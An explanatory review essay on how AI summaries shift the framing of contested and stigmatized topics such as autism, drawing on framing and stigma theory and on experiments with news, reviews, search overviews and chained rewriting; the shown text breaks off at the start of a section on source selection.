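# Whose framing an AI summary adopts on contested and stigmatized topics

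## What a frame is, and where a summary can change it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. ChatGPT is the best-known example. People use these models to summarize other writing, such as news articles, folders of reports and pages of search results. Researchers who test these summaries mostly check them for accuracy, readability and coverage of the main points.

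On subjects such as autism, addiction or a disputed illness, a summary can pass all of those tests and still favor one side. Doctors, people who live with the condition and newspapers often accept many of the same facts but disagree about what the problem is, who has it and what to do about it. A short summary has little room for all of their accounts, so it tends to follow one and reduce the others to a clause or omit them. Communication scholars call such an account a frame. Framing drift is a difference between the frame of a source text and that of its summary.

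### Entman's four functions

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) is the usual starting point, and was written to bring together scattered uses of the word. Entman defines framing in terms of selection and salience. A writer picks some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest, in a way that promotes a particular reading. That reading can include a definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a recommended remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage during the cold war, which presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. A frame need not include all four elements, and many sentences in any text contain none of them.

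Two texts can agree on every fact and differ in frame. Entman retells an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people, 72%, chose the certain option. The researchers then described the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22% chose the certain option.

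Something similar happens in machine summaries. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example of a news article about mislabelled meat in South Africa. The human-written summary reported that, according to a study, shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries can be compatible with the facts, but only the model's passes a judgment.

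Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers, because salience depends on their existing ideas as well as on the text. This caution applies to most of the research on AI summaries.

### Contested topics and stigmatized topics

A topic is contested when informed people or organizations disagree about its facts, values or wording. A stigmatized topic concerns a group that others label, stereotype and treat as lesser. Topics are often both, but they can be one without the other. For example, cosmologists disagree about how fast the universe is expanding, but this doesn't stigmatize any group. Doctors have little doubt about what causes leprosy or how to cure it, yet people who have it still face rejection.

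In *Conceptualizing Stigma*, Link and Phelan (2001) break stigma into components that have to occur together. People single out and label a human difference. Prevailing beliefs link the label to undesirable traits, forming a stereotype. The label separates "them" from "us". The people who carry it lose status, face discrimination and end up with worse outcomes than others. All of this depends on power, so a group without social, economic or political power can stereotype a powerful one without stigmatizing it.

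Link and Phelan chose the word "label" deliberately. An "attribute" or a "condition" is located in the person, whereas a label is attached by other people, and the word leaves open whether it is valid. Their example is women labelled as witches. A label alone can also affect how people react to someone. In a 1987 experiment that they describe, some participants read about a "former mental patient" and others about a "former back-pain patient". Participants who believed that mental patients in general are dangerous tended to reject the former mental patient, but that belief played no part in reactions to the former back-pain patient.

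Rewording a post about addiction to remove stigma can also remove the writer's position on a contested question. Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2024), in *Words Matter*, used Link and Phelan's components to find stigmatizing posts about drug use on the discussion site Reddit, and had language models reword them. One writer professed no empathy for "drug addicts" and put the word "disease" in scare quotes. The reworded version changed the addicts to "individuals facing substance use challenges", which was the aim. But it also changed the "disease" to "these difficulties", and a blunt statement that users usually end up dead to a remark about heartbreaking outcomes. Along with the label, the rewording removed the writer's doubt that addiction is a disease, which is a contested point and not in itself an insult.

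### What clinicians, autistic people and newspapers put first

Autism is both contested and stigmatized, and even a one-line definition of it leans somewhere.

Clinical texts start from diagnosis. Indiana University's *Diagnostic Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder* reproduces the criteria from the DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, which begin with "persistent deficits in social communication and social interaction". The manual also grades severity by how much help a person needs, and the page of the CDC, the US public health agency, lists three levels, from "requires support" to "requires very substantial support". This is deficit framing, which describes a condition mainly as a list of things the person lacks or does wrong. Somebody has to decide who qualifies for help, and a list of difficulties is a reasonable tool for that.

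People with lived experience, meaning knowledge that comes from having a condition or belonging to a group, often start from the encounter between two people. The best-known statement of this view is *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), in which the autistic sociologist Damian Milton described what he called the double empathy problem. He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person fail to understand each other, both experience the failure, so it is "not a singular problem located in any one person". Non-autistic people find the breakdown more jarring because it is unusual for them, while autistic people experience it every day. Milton accepts that autistic people often lack insight into how others think, but argues that non-autistic people also lack insight into how autistic people think. He also grants that deficit definitions may help direct people to support services.

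Researchers disagree about how well Milton's idea of double empathy holds up. In an early experiment, 72 people passed a story along chains, and more got lost when a chain mixed autistic and non-autistic people. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people at three sites and found no difference between mixed chains and the others. That counts against a prediction drawn from Milton's idea. It also gives little support to the deficit view, since autistic chains did about as well overall, though they lost detail somewhat faster on the fictional story. Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, call the concept poorly defined and say researchers conflate it with others. A 2025 review, *Communication in Autistic Adults*, is more favourable and cites findings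 that non-autistic people struggle to understand autistic people's mental states. A summary would go too far if it presented double empathy as settled or as merely a feeling some people have.

Newspapers usually tell sad stories about autism. *Portrayals of autism in the British press* (Karaminis, Gabrielatos and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 24,000 articles from 2011 to 2020. In a sample of passages about boys, roughly a third presented autism as a deficit or disorder and another third as a disability or vulnerability, while 14% linked it with violence and 3% presented it as a difference. In nine out of ten passages, the autistic person did not initiate anything. "Savant" and "genius" appeared mostly in references to fiction. This fits *Digital trends in autism*, a review of media research, which reports "intellectual geniuses" and "inspiring heroes" in film, television and novels. The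 British coverage moved slowly towards describing autism as a difference, but autistic raters who judged the same newspapers for *Language Matters in British Newspapers* (Karaminis, Botha and colleagues, 2024) saw little progress.

How an article frames autism is correlated with who speaks in it. Wodziński, Kamińska and Moskalewicz (2025), in *The image of autism in the Polish press 2009–2020*, coded 1,352 articles and found autistic people speaking in 42. Half of those had a positive tone, compared with one of the 58 articles in which health professionals were the main voice. When the professionals' articles said what should change, it was mostly the autistic person, while articles with autistic speakers mostly said the surroundings should change. Journalists chose whom to quote and for what sort of story, so the figures can't show that the speaker changed the tone. The correlation still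 matters for summaries, because a summary that leaves out a speaker will often leave out a frame as well.

### An invented example: ten texts on autism

Suppose a user wants a summary of ten short texts on autism, each 600 words long. The texts are invented, as are these extracts.

- Four are press stories about tragedy. "Maria has not had a real conversation with her son in nine years. Autism took him, she says, and no doctor can tell her how to get him back."
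- Two are press stories about hidden genius. "His teachers had written him off. Then the silent boy from the back row sat down at the piano and played a sonata he had heard once."
- Three are clinical. "The patient shows marked deficits in social reciprocity and rarely starts a conversation. We recommend structured social-skills training."
- One is an essay by an autistic adult. "My colleagues say I am hard to read. I find them hard to read too, but nobody sends them on a course."

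Nothing in the clinical extract contradicts the essay. The same person could be the subject of both. Entman's four functions bring out the difference:

| Texts | Problem | Cause | Moral judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy (4) | A family has lost a child | Autism, as an outside force | The parent is brave, the child a victim | A cure or a rescue |
| Hidden genius (2) | Nobody noticed a gift | Other people's low expectations | Talent proves the person's worth | Discovery |
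| Clinical (3) | The person has social deficits | Left open | None stated | Training and support |
| Essay (1) | Two sides misread each other | A mismatch between them | It is unfair that only one side has to adapt | Both sides adapt |

A plausible summary might read, "Autism is a disorder that impairs social communication and puts a heavy strain on families. Some autistic people have remarkable talents, and therapy can help." Every clause has support somewhere in the ten texts, but the summary leaves out the essay's claim. Adding "Some autistic people also feel misunderstood" would not restore it, because the essay's claim is about two parties and the added sentence reports only one party's feelings. Entman similarly complained that journalists confuse including a few opposing facts with challenging the dominant frame.

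### Where a frame can enter

Some of what shapes the summary happens before the model processes any of the ten texts. Models learn largely from internet text, including the prevailing attitudes to autism in it. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, play four characters working on a group task, one of them autistic, and then interviewed each character. Over 120 runs, the model tended to describe the autistic character as struggling and the other three as responsible for making allowances. That framing is much closer to the clinical extract than to the essay. The experiment can't isolate the training text as the cause, because developers also adjust models after that stage and the prompt singled out one character as autistic.

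The user's wording can also introduce a frame. "What treatments work for autism?" frames autism as the problem and treatment as the remedy, while "Why do autistic and non-autistic colleagues misunderstand each other?" frames the problem as mutual misunderstanding, which implies a different type of remedy. Wording can greatly change how human respondents answer. Entman cites survey research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

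If the user has not supplied the texts, the system has to search for documents and pass some of them to the model, a step called retrieval. Many systems score documents by how closely they match the query. An essay that never mentions treatment may well score badly on a question about treatment, and so may not reach the model.

A model may not use every text it receives. It may favour a text because of the name attached to it (source preference), so a hospital's name might help the clinical texts. It may also favour whatever appears more than once (repetition bias), so four tragedy stories that echo one another could outweigh an essay that makes its point once.

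Order matters in Entman's account because placement is one way to make information salient. Both the texts in the model's input and the sentences in its output have an order. If the summary opens with mutual misunderstanding, the deficits read as one side's description of a shared difficulty, whereas if it opens with the deficits, the essay reads as a complaint about the diagnosis.

A summary's length alone can weaken a frame. The ten texts total 6,000 words, so a 120-word summary keeps one word in fifty. Divided proportionally, that gives the press 72 words, the clinicians 36 and the essay 12. Twelve words are enough to state that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other and both could adapt, but not to give a reason for believing it. Next to 36 words of clinical detail, the unsupported claim will probably look weak.

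A summary can also change a frame through word choice. "Suffers from autism" and "is autistic" can report the same diagnosis, but the first adds a judgment about what being autistic is like. Verbs of attribution add judgments less visibly, as when clinicians "find" and autistic people "feel". The most familiar term is not a neutral default either. Entman, citing the sociologist William Gamson, observes that a frame can become so established in a term, such as "affirmative action", that anyone who uses another word risks seeming less credible or not being understood. "Disorder" may have become such a term in writing about autism.

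### One text, many texts, or none

How many of these steps occur depends on what the model has to work from. A single supplied text is the easiest case to study, because the model doesn't retrieve or choose among sources, and a researcher can compare the summary with the original to look for changes in framing. Pastorino and Moosavi studied one-sentence summaries of single BBC articles and found that several large models framed the news more often than human writers did. Their results bear on compression and word choice, but not on what happens when a system has to find or merge sources.

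A summary of many texts has no single original frame to drift from. The ten texts contain four frames, so we have to ask which ones the summary keeps and in what proportion. One possible measure is representativeness, or how well the summary captures a given contributor's opinion. The invented summary above captures the clinicians' opinions well and misses the essayist's entirely, though it might still satisfy a user who wanted to know what the ten texts mostly contain.

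When a model answers from memory, there are no source texts, so framing drift in the strict sense cannot occur. The training data and the wording of the question mostly determine the framing, and the reader has nothing to check the answer against. Many chatbots search the web for some questions and answer others from memory, so if two people ask about autism on the same day, one may get a summary of web sources and the other an answer from memory.

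## Framing drift between a text and its summary

The main experiments comparing single texts with their summaries use news articles and product reviews. Their results apply to writing about autism or addiction only by analogy, but they give some idea of which changes are common and how well current methods detect them.

### Four kinds of drift

A summary can add a frame, drop one, swap one for another, or flatten one into neutral wording. The examples below of dropping, swapping and flattening are possible summaries of the invented essay in which an autistic adult complains that colleagues are just as hard to read but never get sent on a course. The example of adding a frame needs a plainer source.

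- Added: "The clinic will offer autism assessments from May" becomes "Desperate families will finally get answers about autism."
- Dropped: the essay becomes "An autistic adult describes working in an office."
- Swapped: the essay becomes "An autistic adult explains how poor social skills cause trouble at work."
- Flattened: the essay becomes "An autistic adult notes that communication at work can be difficult for both sides."

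The flattened version keeps the point that the misunderstanding is mutual but omits the complaint that only one side has to take the course. In Entman's terms, it keeps the definition of the problem but omits the moral judgment.

Readers may notice an added frame because loaded words stand out, but nothing in the other three summaries would alert someone who hadn't read the essay. Researchers who judge summaries without checking them against the source have the same difficulty.

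### How often summaries contain a frame

Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems, and had a jury of three OpenAI models vote on whether each one was framed. A summary counted as framed if it presented the article through an identifiable lens, such as evaluative wording, a claim about who was responsible, or selective emphasis. An expert in framing analysis then labelled 320 of the summaries by hand, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. Agreement between the jury and the expert was decent but far from complete, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

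The jury made mistakes in both directions. The experts agreed with 77.8% of its "framed" labels, but they also found a frame in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had passed as unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the jury's counts. If F is the share of summaries that the jury flags, then:

calibrated rate = F × 0.778 + (1 − F) × 0.163

If the jury flags 40% of a system's summaries, the calibrated rate is 0.4 × 0.778 + 0.6 × 0.163, or about 41%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But a system with no flagged summaries would get a rate of 16%, and one with all its summaries flagged would get 78%. The correction therefore shrinks differences between systems, so a ten-point gap in the jury's count becomes about six points. It also assumes that the jury errs equally often on every system and topic, which can't be checked well with 320 expert labels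 spread over 27 systems, or about 12 each.

By the same measure, about 53% of human-written summaries of political news also contained a frame, compared with 31% in health and science, the lowest of the six topics. Nearly all of the most capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many also exceeded it on health and science. Smaller models often fell below the human rate, but this doesn't show that their summaries were better, since some were too poor to convey a frame at all.

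Models given further training on BBC articles and their human-written summaries framed less than the same models without that training, by about 8 to 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Much of the extra framing may therefore come from the models' default writing style, which developers can change. Within a family of models, the larger versions framed slightly less, so size alone doesn't explain the extra framing.

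These figures measure how often the jury found framing in the summaries, not how often that framing differed from the source article's. A faithful summary of an indignant article should probably be indignant too, and the jury would flag it, but it would probably pass a bland summary of the same article. The human baseline helps because the human writers worked from the same articles, but it can't show which individual summaries departed from their source.

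The systems are also old, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the summaries come from collections that other researchers published in 2024. Newer comparisons with human writers don't necessarily measure framing. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) covers recent models from five families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, but its human raters scored informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness instead. Newer models have been tested on political slant, undoing a frame and repeated summarizing, but none of these tests repeats Pastorino and Moosavi's count.

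### Changes of tone and their effect on readers

A simpler method is to label the tone of a text and of its summary, then count how often the labels differ. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, did this for broadcast interviews and Amazon reviews, using GPT-4o-mini to label each text as positive, negative or neutral. Averaged over the models tested, the summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases. The paper calls this framing bias, but tone is only one part of a frame. A summary could turn the autistic adult's essay into an account of social deficits without changing its tone.

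In 10.12% of cases the summary also gave too much weight to the opening of the source. The researchers split each source into thirds and computed how similar each third was in meaning to the summary. They counted a case when the opening third's score was more than 0.05 higher than the middle third's, a cut-off they describe as a simple heuristic. A summary of a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints could leave out the complaints. A summary of a magazine feature that opens with the diagnostic criteria could leave out the autistic person's own account on the second page.

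In replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report that two models from 2025, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, changed the tone of 46% and 42% of the interviews, compared with 22% to 26% for the four models in the original experiment. All of these models are small or medium-sized by current standards except GPT-3.5, which is an old model.

Some of the measured drift is probably noise. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, the two labels would disagree about 15% of the time even with no drift. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary, so the real figure should be lower. Still, three of the original four models changed the tone of only 14.5% to 16% of reviews, which is uncomfortably close to 15%.

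The direction of the changes is more informative than the total. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, breaks the changes down by direction. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6% to 7% of summaries for three models and 21% for the fourth. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at no more than 2.2% in either direction. In interviews, most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions. The most common drift in tone was therefore toward neutral, though models also turned 7% to 9% of the interviews from neutral to negative.

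The revised paper adds an experiment in which people were more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a model's summary than after reading the original review. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people took part, and those who read summaries said they would buy in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the reviews. The paper's headline figure of "32% more likely" is the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 60%. Readers of the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

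But for this experiment the researchers chose summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the earlier version's breakdown, only about 4% of review summaries did that. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong tone can change what people choose, at least when choosing headphones. It doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary, and the more common drift from positive to neutral might well put buyers off.

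One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and that some changes of emphasis are reasonable editing. The researchers replied that people could not write summaries at the scale models do, so the models' drift should be judged by whether it is acceptable. This seems right for a company deciding whether to publish the summaries, but it leaves open whether models drift more than people do.

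The effects on readers are less clear for news. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite real political articles as full articles, not summaries, in four versions that combined neutral or extreme sentiment with balanced or one-sided framing. Each version went to 45 American readers, and another 45 read the original. The paper's abstract and introduction describe the main result differently. According to the abstract, extreme sentiment increased negative emotions and lowered trust, while framing had subtler effects. According to the introduction, sentiment made little difference and framing mattered more for perceived bias. A modest effect would also be hard to measure reliably with 45 readers per version.

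Readers also trusted the article slightly more when told that a language model had modified it. They saw balanced articles with extreme sentiment as more biased, which fits an older finding that people with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as hostile to their side. If this holds for summaries, a summary that faithfully reports two angry camps may look biased, and readers' impressions would be a poor test of whether a summary has kept its source's frames. Neither this experiment nor the shopping one measured stigma, where the effects may differ.

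### A partisan tilt, or a collapse into the centre

Politics is the best-studied case of summaries favoring one frame over another, and the results seem to conflict. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, found a tilt towards the Democrats in summaries of 20,344 news articles on abortion, gun control, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models wrote a default, a pro-Democratic and a pro-Republican summary of each article. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. If the default summaries are harder to separate from the pro-Democratic ones than from the pro-Republican ones, their wording must be closer to the Democratic wording.

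The index is the accuracy in telling default summaries from Democratic ones minus the accuracy in telling them from Republican ones. For example, accuracies of 55% and 60% would give −5 points, a Democratic tilt. The index averaged −2.8 points over all topics and models. The most extreme value was −9.5, for Google's PaLM 2 on gun control, while another model, Vicuna, averaged almost exactly zero. On abortion, the accuracies were between 52% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing, so even the openly partisan summaries were often hard to tell from the default ones.

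This is fairly weak evidence of drift, because the index never compares a summary with its article. The articles came from Google News, and if they already used more Democratic than Republican vocabulary, a faithful summary would too. The models may also exaggerate more when they imitate Republicans, which would push the Republican set further from the default even if the default had no tilt. All four models are also several generations old.

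Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, and found that their summaries tended to shift towards the centre. They used 1,000 articles, split evenly between left, centre and right according to labels from the media-rating site AllSides. Each model wrote short summaries under four instructions: to be faithful, to be centrist, to lean left or to lean right. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine, then labelled all the summaries.

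Summaries written under the "faithful" instruction got the same label as their article only 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Across the four instructions, summaries whose label differed from their article's were usually labelled "centre" and rarely the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues call this centre-collapse and suggest that cautious safety training may cause it, but they didn't test this.

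Using Gemini as the judge casts serious doubt on the figure for faithful summaries. When the models labelled original articles in a separate part of the study, even the best agreed with AllSides only 48% of the time, and the commercial models, including Gemini, chose "centre" too often. Even if a summarizer had copied each article in full, Gemini would probably have mislabelled more than half of the copies. The scores for faithful summaries may therefore reflect little more than Gemini's labelling errors.

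The results for deliberately slanted summaries are more convincing because the instruction establishes which slant each summary should have. Gemini recognised 95% of Grok 4's left-leaning summaries as left-leaning and 83% of its right-leaning ones as right-leaning. For GPT-5, the figures were 89% and 61%. Smaller open models rarely produced a recognisably right-leaning summary. Most of the models were therefore worse at writing from the right than from the left, unless Gemini was worse at recognising right-leaning summaries.

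Summaries can collapse toward the centre and still tilt slightly to one side, and a tilt of three points on Vijay and colleagues' index is small enough for both to be true. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) is harder to reconcile with centre-collapse because it found the opposite. In that study, 13 open models merged articles from left, centre and right outlets into one summary, and the merged summaries under-represented centrist content and over-represented partisan content. Merging differs from summarizing one article, and the study used a different classifier to label the text. Until someone runs both classifiers on the same summaries, it's hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from what each classifier counts as centrist.

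### Whether neutral wording is itself a frame

Some of these measures treat neutral wording as the absence of a frame. One of Huang and colleagues' five fairness scores rises with the share of sentences that are neutral in tone, so a summarizer could improve it by making every sentence neutral. On Entman's account this is a mistake, because framing works through selection and emphasis as well as through loaded words. "Autism is a disorder involving persistent deficits in social communication" is neutral in tone, but it places the problem in the autistic person and leaves out the people they communicate with.

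Flattening affects some frames more than others. In the invented set of ten texts, the clinical ones contain no moral judgment, so they lose nothing when reworded neutrally. The essay's complaint about unfairness is a moral judgment and would be the first thing removed. A model that moves every text towards a calm, analytical style would therefore tend to favour the clinical frame, even if it had no preference for clinicians as a source. This is an inference from what flattening removes, and none of the studies here tested it directly on autism.

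There is still a decent case for neutral wording, since someone who asks for a summary of a slanted article may want the facts without the slant, and repeating a writer's insults can do harm. Attribution sometimes lets a summary include the writer's judgment without adopting it. For example, "The writer objects that only autistic staff have to take a course" presents the objection as the writer's, in a tone no more heated than a summary that leaves the objection out.

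What counts as neutral also depends on the request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to grade models' answers for neutrality, using standards drawn from interviews with senior experts. It concludes that neutrality "does not admit a single scalar definition". Under its standards, writing from a perspective the user asked for is neutral and refusing is a failure, but a question about values calls for a balanced presentation. The same distinction seems sensible for summaries. A user who asks for a summary of the essay should get the essayist's view, while a user who asks what autism is should not get that view presented as the model's own.

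### Preserving a frame

One remedy for flattening, where it is a fault, is to tell the model to keep the frame. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) tried this in *News is More than a Collection of Facts* with moral framing, language that presents something as right or wrong. Their opening example is an article that quotes NGOs condemning a US climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate but would lose the force of the condemnation, which the journalist had chosen to quote.

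They compared five ways of prompting for a summary of up to 200 words:

- The plain prompt just asked for a summary.
- The direct prompt asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing.
- A two-step prompt had the model list the morally loaded words first and then write a summary that kept them.
- Another prompt supplied a list of such words from human annotators, which would be impractical in normal use.
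- The last prompt supplied a list from a small model trained on the human annotations.

Eight media and communication experts rated summaries of 24 articles on a scale from 1 to 5. Summaries from the plain prompt averaged 2.83, and those made with the trained model's word list scored highest, at 3.96. The other three methods also beat the plain prompt, but the sample was too small to separate the four alternatives from one another. Members of the public rated summaries of 60 articles and saw a smaller improvement, from 3.15 to 3.40. Automatic scores of summary quality stayed about the same, except for a slight drop with the direct prompt.

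The experts also explained their ratings, and the researchers sorted the explanations into categories that resemble the four kinds of drift. For the plain summaries, 58% of the explanations concerned lost moral framing and 3% concerned added framing. With the two-step prompt, losses fell to 21% but additions rose to 23%. That prompt told the model to look for moral language but gave it little help in finding it, and the model added some to passages where the article had been neutral. With the trained word list, losses and additions were 2% each.

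Quotation seems to be part of the explanation. The articles contained about four quotations each, and the plain summaries kept about one. The prompts with word lists raised this to between three and four. Quoting is a fairly safe way to keep a frame, since it preserves the speaker's own words and attributes them. Writing about autism would need a different word list, because much of the disagreement there is expressed through "deficit" and "difference", and neither is an obviously moral word.

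A summary that preserves a text's framing also preserves any problems with it. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce stereotypes, and suggest showing readers a framing-sensitive summary alongside a neutral one. This would help with a hostile article about addiction, for example, because a faithful summary needs to convey the hostility, but a reader may also want to know what the article says apart from it.

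### Recognising a frame and reversing it

Another remedy is to have a model correct the drift afterwards. A September 2026 test, reported in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026), suggests that this is much harder than it sounds. Liu used a model to produce nine altered versions of each of 60 short news articles, 540 in all. Each version kept the facts but changed one aspect of the presentation: the evaluative words, who appears as the main actor in a sentence, or the order of the information. Liu had a record of each edit, and so knew exactly what a successful correction would have to undo.

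Three recent Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6, then read each altered article without seeing the original. They had to identify the type and direction of the framing, then rewrite the article with as little framing as possible. The rewrites scored about 0.84 on a 0-to-1 scale for keeping the facts, but they reversed only 4% to 7% of the recorded edits. When a model had correctly identified both the type and the direction, it still reversed only 7.1% of the edits (75 of 1,052).

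The models were poor at recognizing framing alterations. DeepSeek and Qwen identified both the type and the direction correctly in about 13% of cases. Kimi did so in 31%, but it also reported a framing problem in 75% of the unaltered articles. Letting the models reason at length before answering made no consistent difference. They detected loaded words most easily and had the most trouble undoing changes of order, which they reversed only 1% to 4% of the time.

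The low reversal rates partly reflect how strict the test is. A model that can't see the original can't recover its paragraph order, and several orders might be equally fair. A rewrite could also make an article more neutral without undoing the specific edits Liu recorded. In practice, a system checking its own summary can usually compare it with the source, which should be easier. The result is more worrying for someone who has only the summary and asks a second model to remove the bias, because that model may correctly describe the slant and still return a text that keeps most of it.

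### When models summarize summaries

Text increasingly passes through several models before anyone reads it. A company might use one to condense a report, a news site might use another to rewrite the result, and a search engine might summarize the news story. Small shifts in framing could cancel out or build up.

The evidence so far is that changes build up over repeated rewriting, and in a consistent direction. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, with each step receiving only the previous step's output. They measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. They tested for convergence by fitting a line that predicted a text's final value from its starting value. A slope near zero means that texts end up near the same value wherever they began, and the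 researchers call that value an attractor. Convergence was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instruction was loose, such as to take inspiration from the text, than when the model had to rephrase it without changing the meaning.

The models in that study are now old, but Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found similar behaviour with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each step in their chains asked the model to pass on the important parts of a message to another AI. One experiment used a 195-word invented news story about library renovations, with 26 trackable details. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details remained. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, so much shorter chains would also lose many details. When the researchers asked for a final version for a human reader, almost none of the lost details returned.

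The outline of the story survived, including the main names and places. Hedges, quotations and attributions mostly disappeared, which can change a frame even if every other word stays the same. "Clinicians describe autism as a deficit" reports one group's account, while "autism is a deficit" presents that account as a fact. In the other experiments, texts that started out certain or doubtful, emotional or calm, converged on moderate confidence, muted emotion and an analytical structure. When a text contained several competing arguments, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones dropped out.

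The instruction to share the important parts encourages some of this loss, since the model has to decide at every step what is unimportant. But *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also describes distortion in chains of repeated translation, where it grew with the length of the chain and often with the number of languages and models involved. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people who summarized other people's summaries of scientific studies kept fewer key phrases than a control group. They lost more about the studies' outcomes and conclusions than about peripheral details such as how long a study had lasted. Some of the loss therefore comes from repeated summarizing itself, whether people or models do it.

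Readers may not notice framing drift. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave some participants the original texts and others versions that had been relayed through 100 steps. Those who read the relayed versions found them more credible and polished, but remembered fewer of the facts and saw less balance between viewpoints.

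## Which sources reach the summary

When a system finds its own documents, a text can drop out at three points. The search may not return it, the model may use other texts instead, or the summary may draw on it without citing it. Suppose the search misses the invented essay in which an autistic adult says that colleagues are just as hard to read. The essay's claim can then reach the summary only through the model's training data, which includes such essays. But in Park and colleagues' simulations, the model's default framing of autism was much closer to the clinical one. A summary will therefore rarely adopt a frame that is missing from the retrieved texts.

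In a commercial product, outsiders can see the query, the answer and the citations, but not all the documents the search returned. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can give the model a fixed set of documents and isolate how it selects among them, but the task is less realistic.

### What the search returns

The most widely seen AI summaries are probably Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results and reach more than two billion people. A version of Google's Gemini model writes them from web pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches and got an overview for 65% of those phrased as questions, compared with 10% of the rest.

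The wording of a search affects what the AI overview contains. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes a study at the Australian research centre ADM+S of two conspiracy theories: that the trails behind aircraft ("chemtrails") are a secret programme to change the weather, and that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a plot to monitor and control residents. For a week in January 2026, the researchers compared general searches with searches a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation". The believers' wording produced notably different overviews. Most of these rejected the theory, but often they just called it misinformation without giving a reason. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

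Google replied that overviews aim "to match content from the web to the words in your query". This is a reasonable description of a search engine, but it also explains how a user's framing can carry over into the results, on autism as well as on conspiracy theories. The conspiracy theories are false, however, while the essay's view of autism is one side of a real disagreement.

Even trivial changes to a query's wording can change the sources. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues made small edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. They scored the similarity of the source lists from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), giving more weight to sources near the top. For AI Overviews, running the same query twice gave a score of 0.69, and a small edit lowered it to 0.49. Ordinary search results were more stable,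 scoring 0.86 for a repeated query and 0.74 after an edit. The more an overview's sources changed, the more its text tended to change (a correlation of 0.62). Two people asking the same question about autism could therefore get different summaries because of a small difference in wording.

Changing the language of the query has a larger effect. In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) submitted the same health queries in English and in a local language in four Asian countries. In Japan, local sites received 17% of the citations for English queries and 58% for Japanese ones. In South Korea, the share rose from 3% to 36%. These counts don't measure framing, but the paper's comparison with Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, suggests that sources and framing can change together. Baidu's overviews were more supportive of traditional Chinese medicine than Google's, and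 also gave clearer safety warnings. Baidu uses both a different model and different sources, so either could explain the difference.

An overview's sources often differ from the search results below it. Grossman and colleagues found that, for an average query, only 18% of the pages in either list appeared in both. Xu and colleagues compared whole websites instead of individual pages and still found that 30% of the sites cited in overviews were not on the first page of results. A user who sees the autistic adult's essay among the ordinary results therefore can't conclude that the overview drew on it.

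### What the model picks

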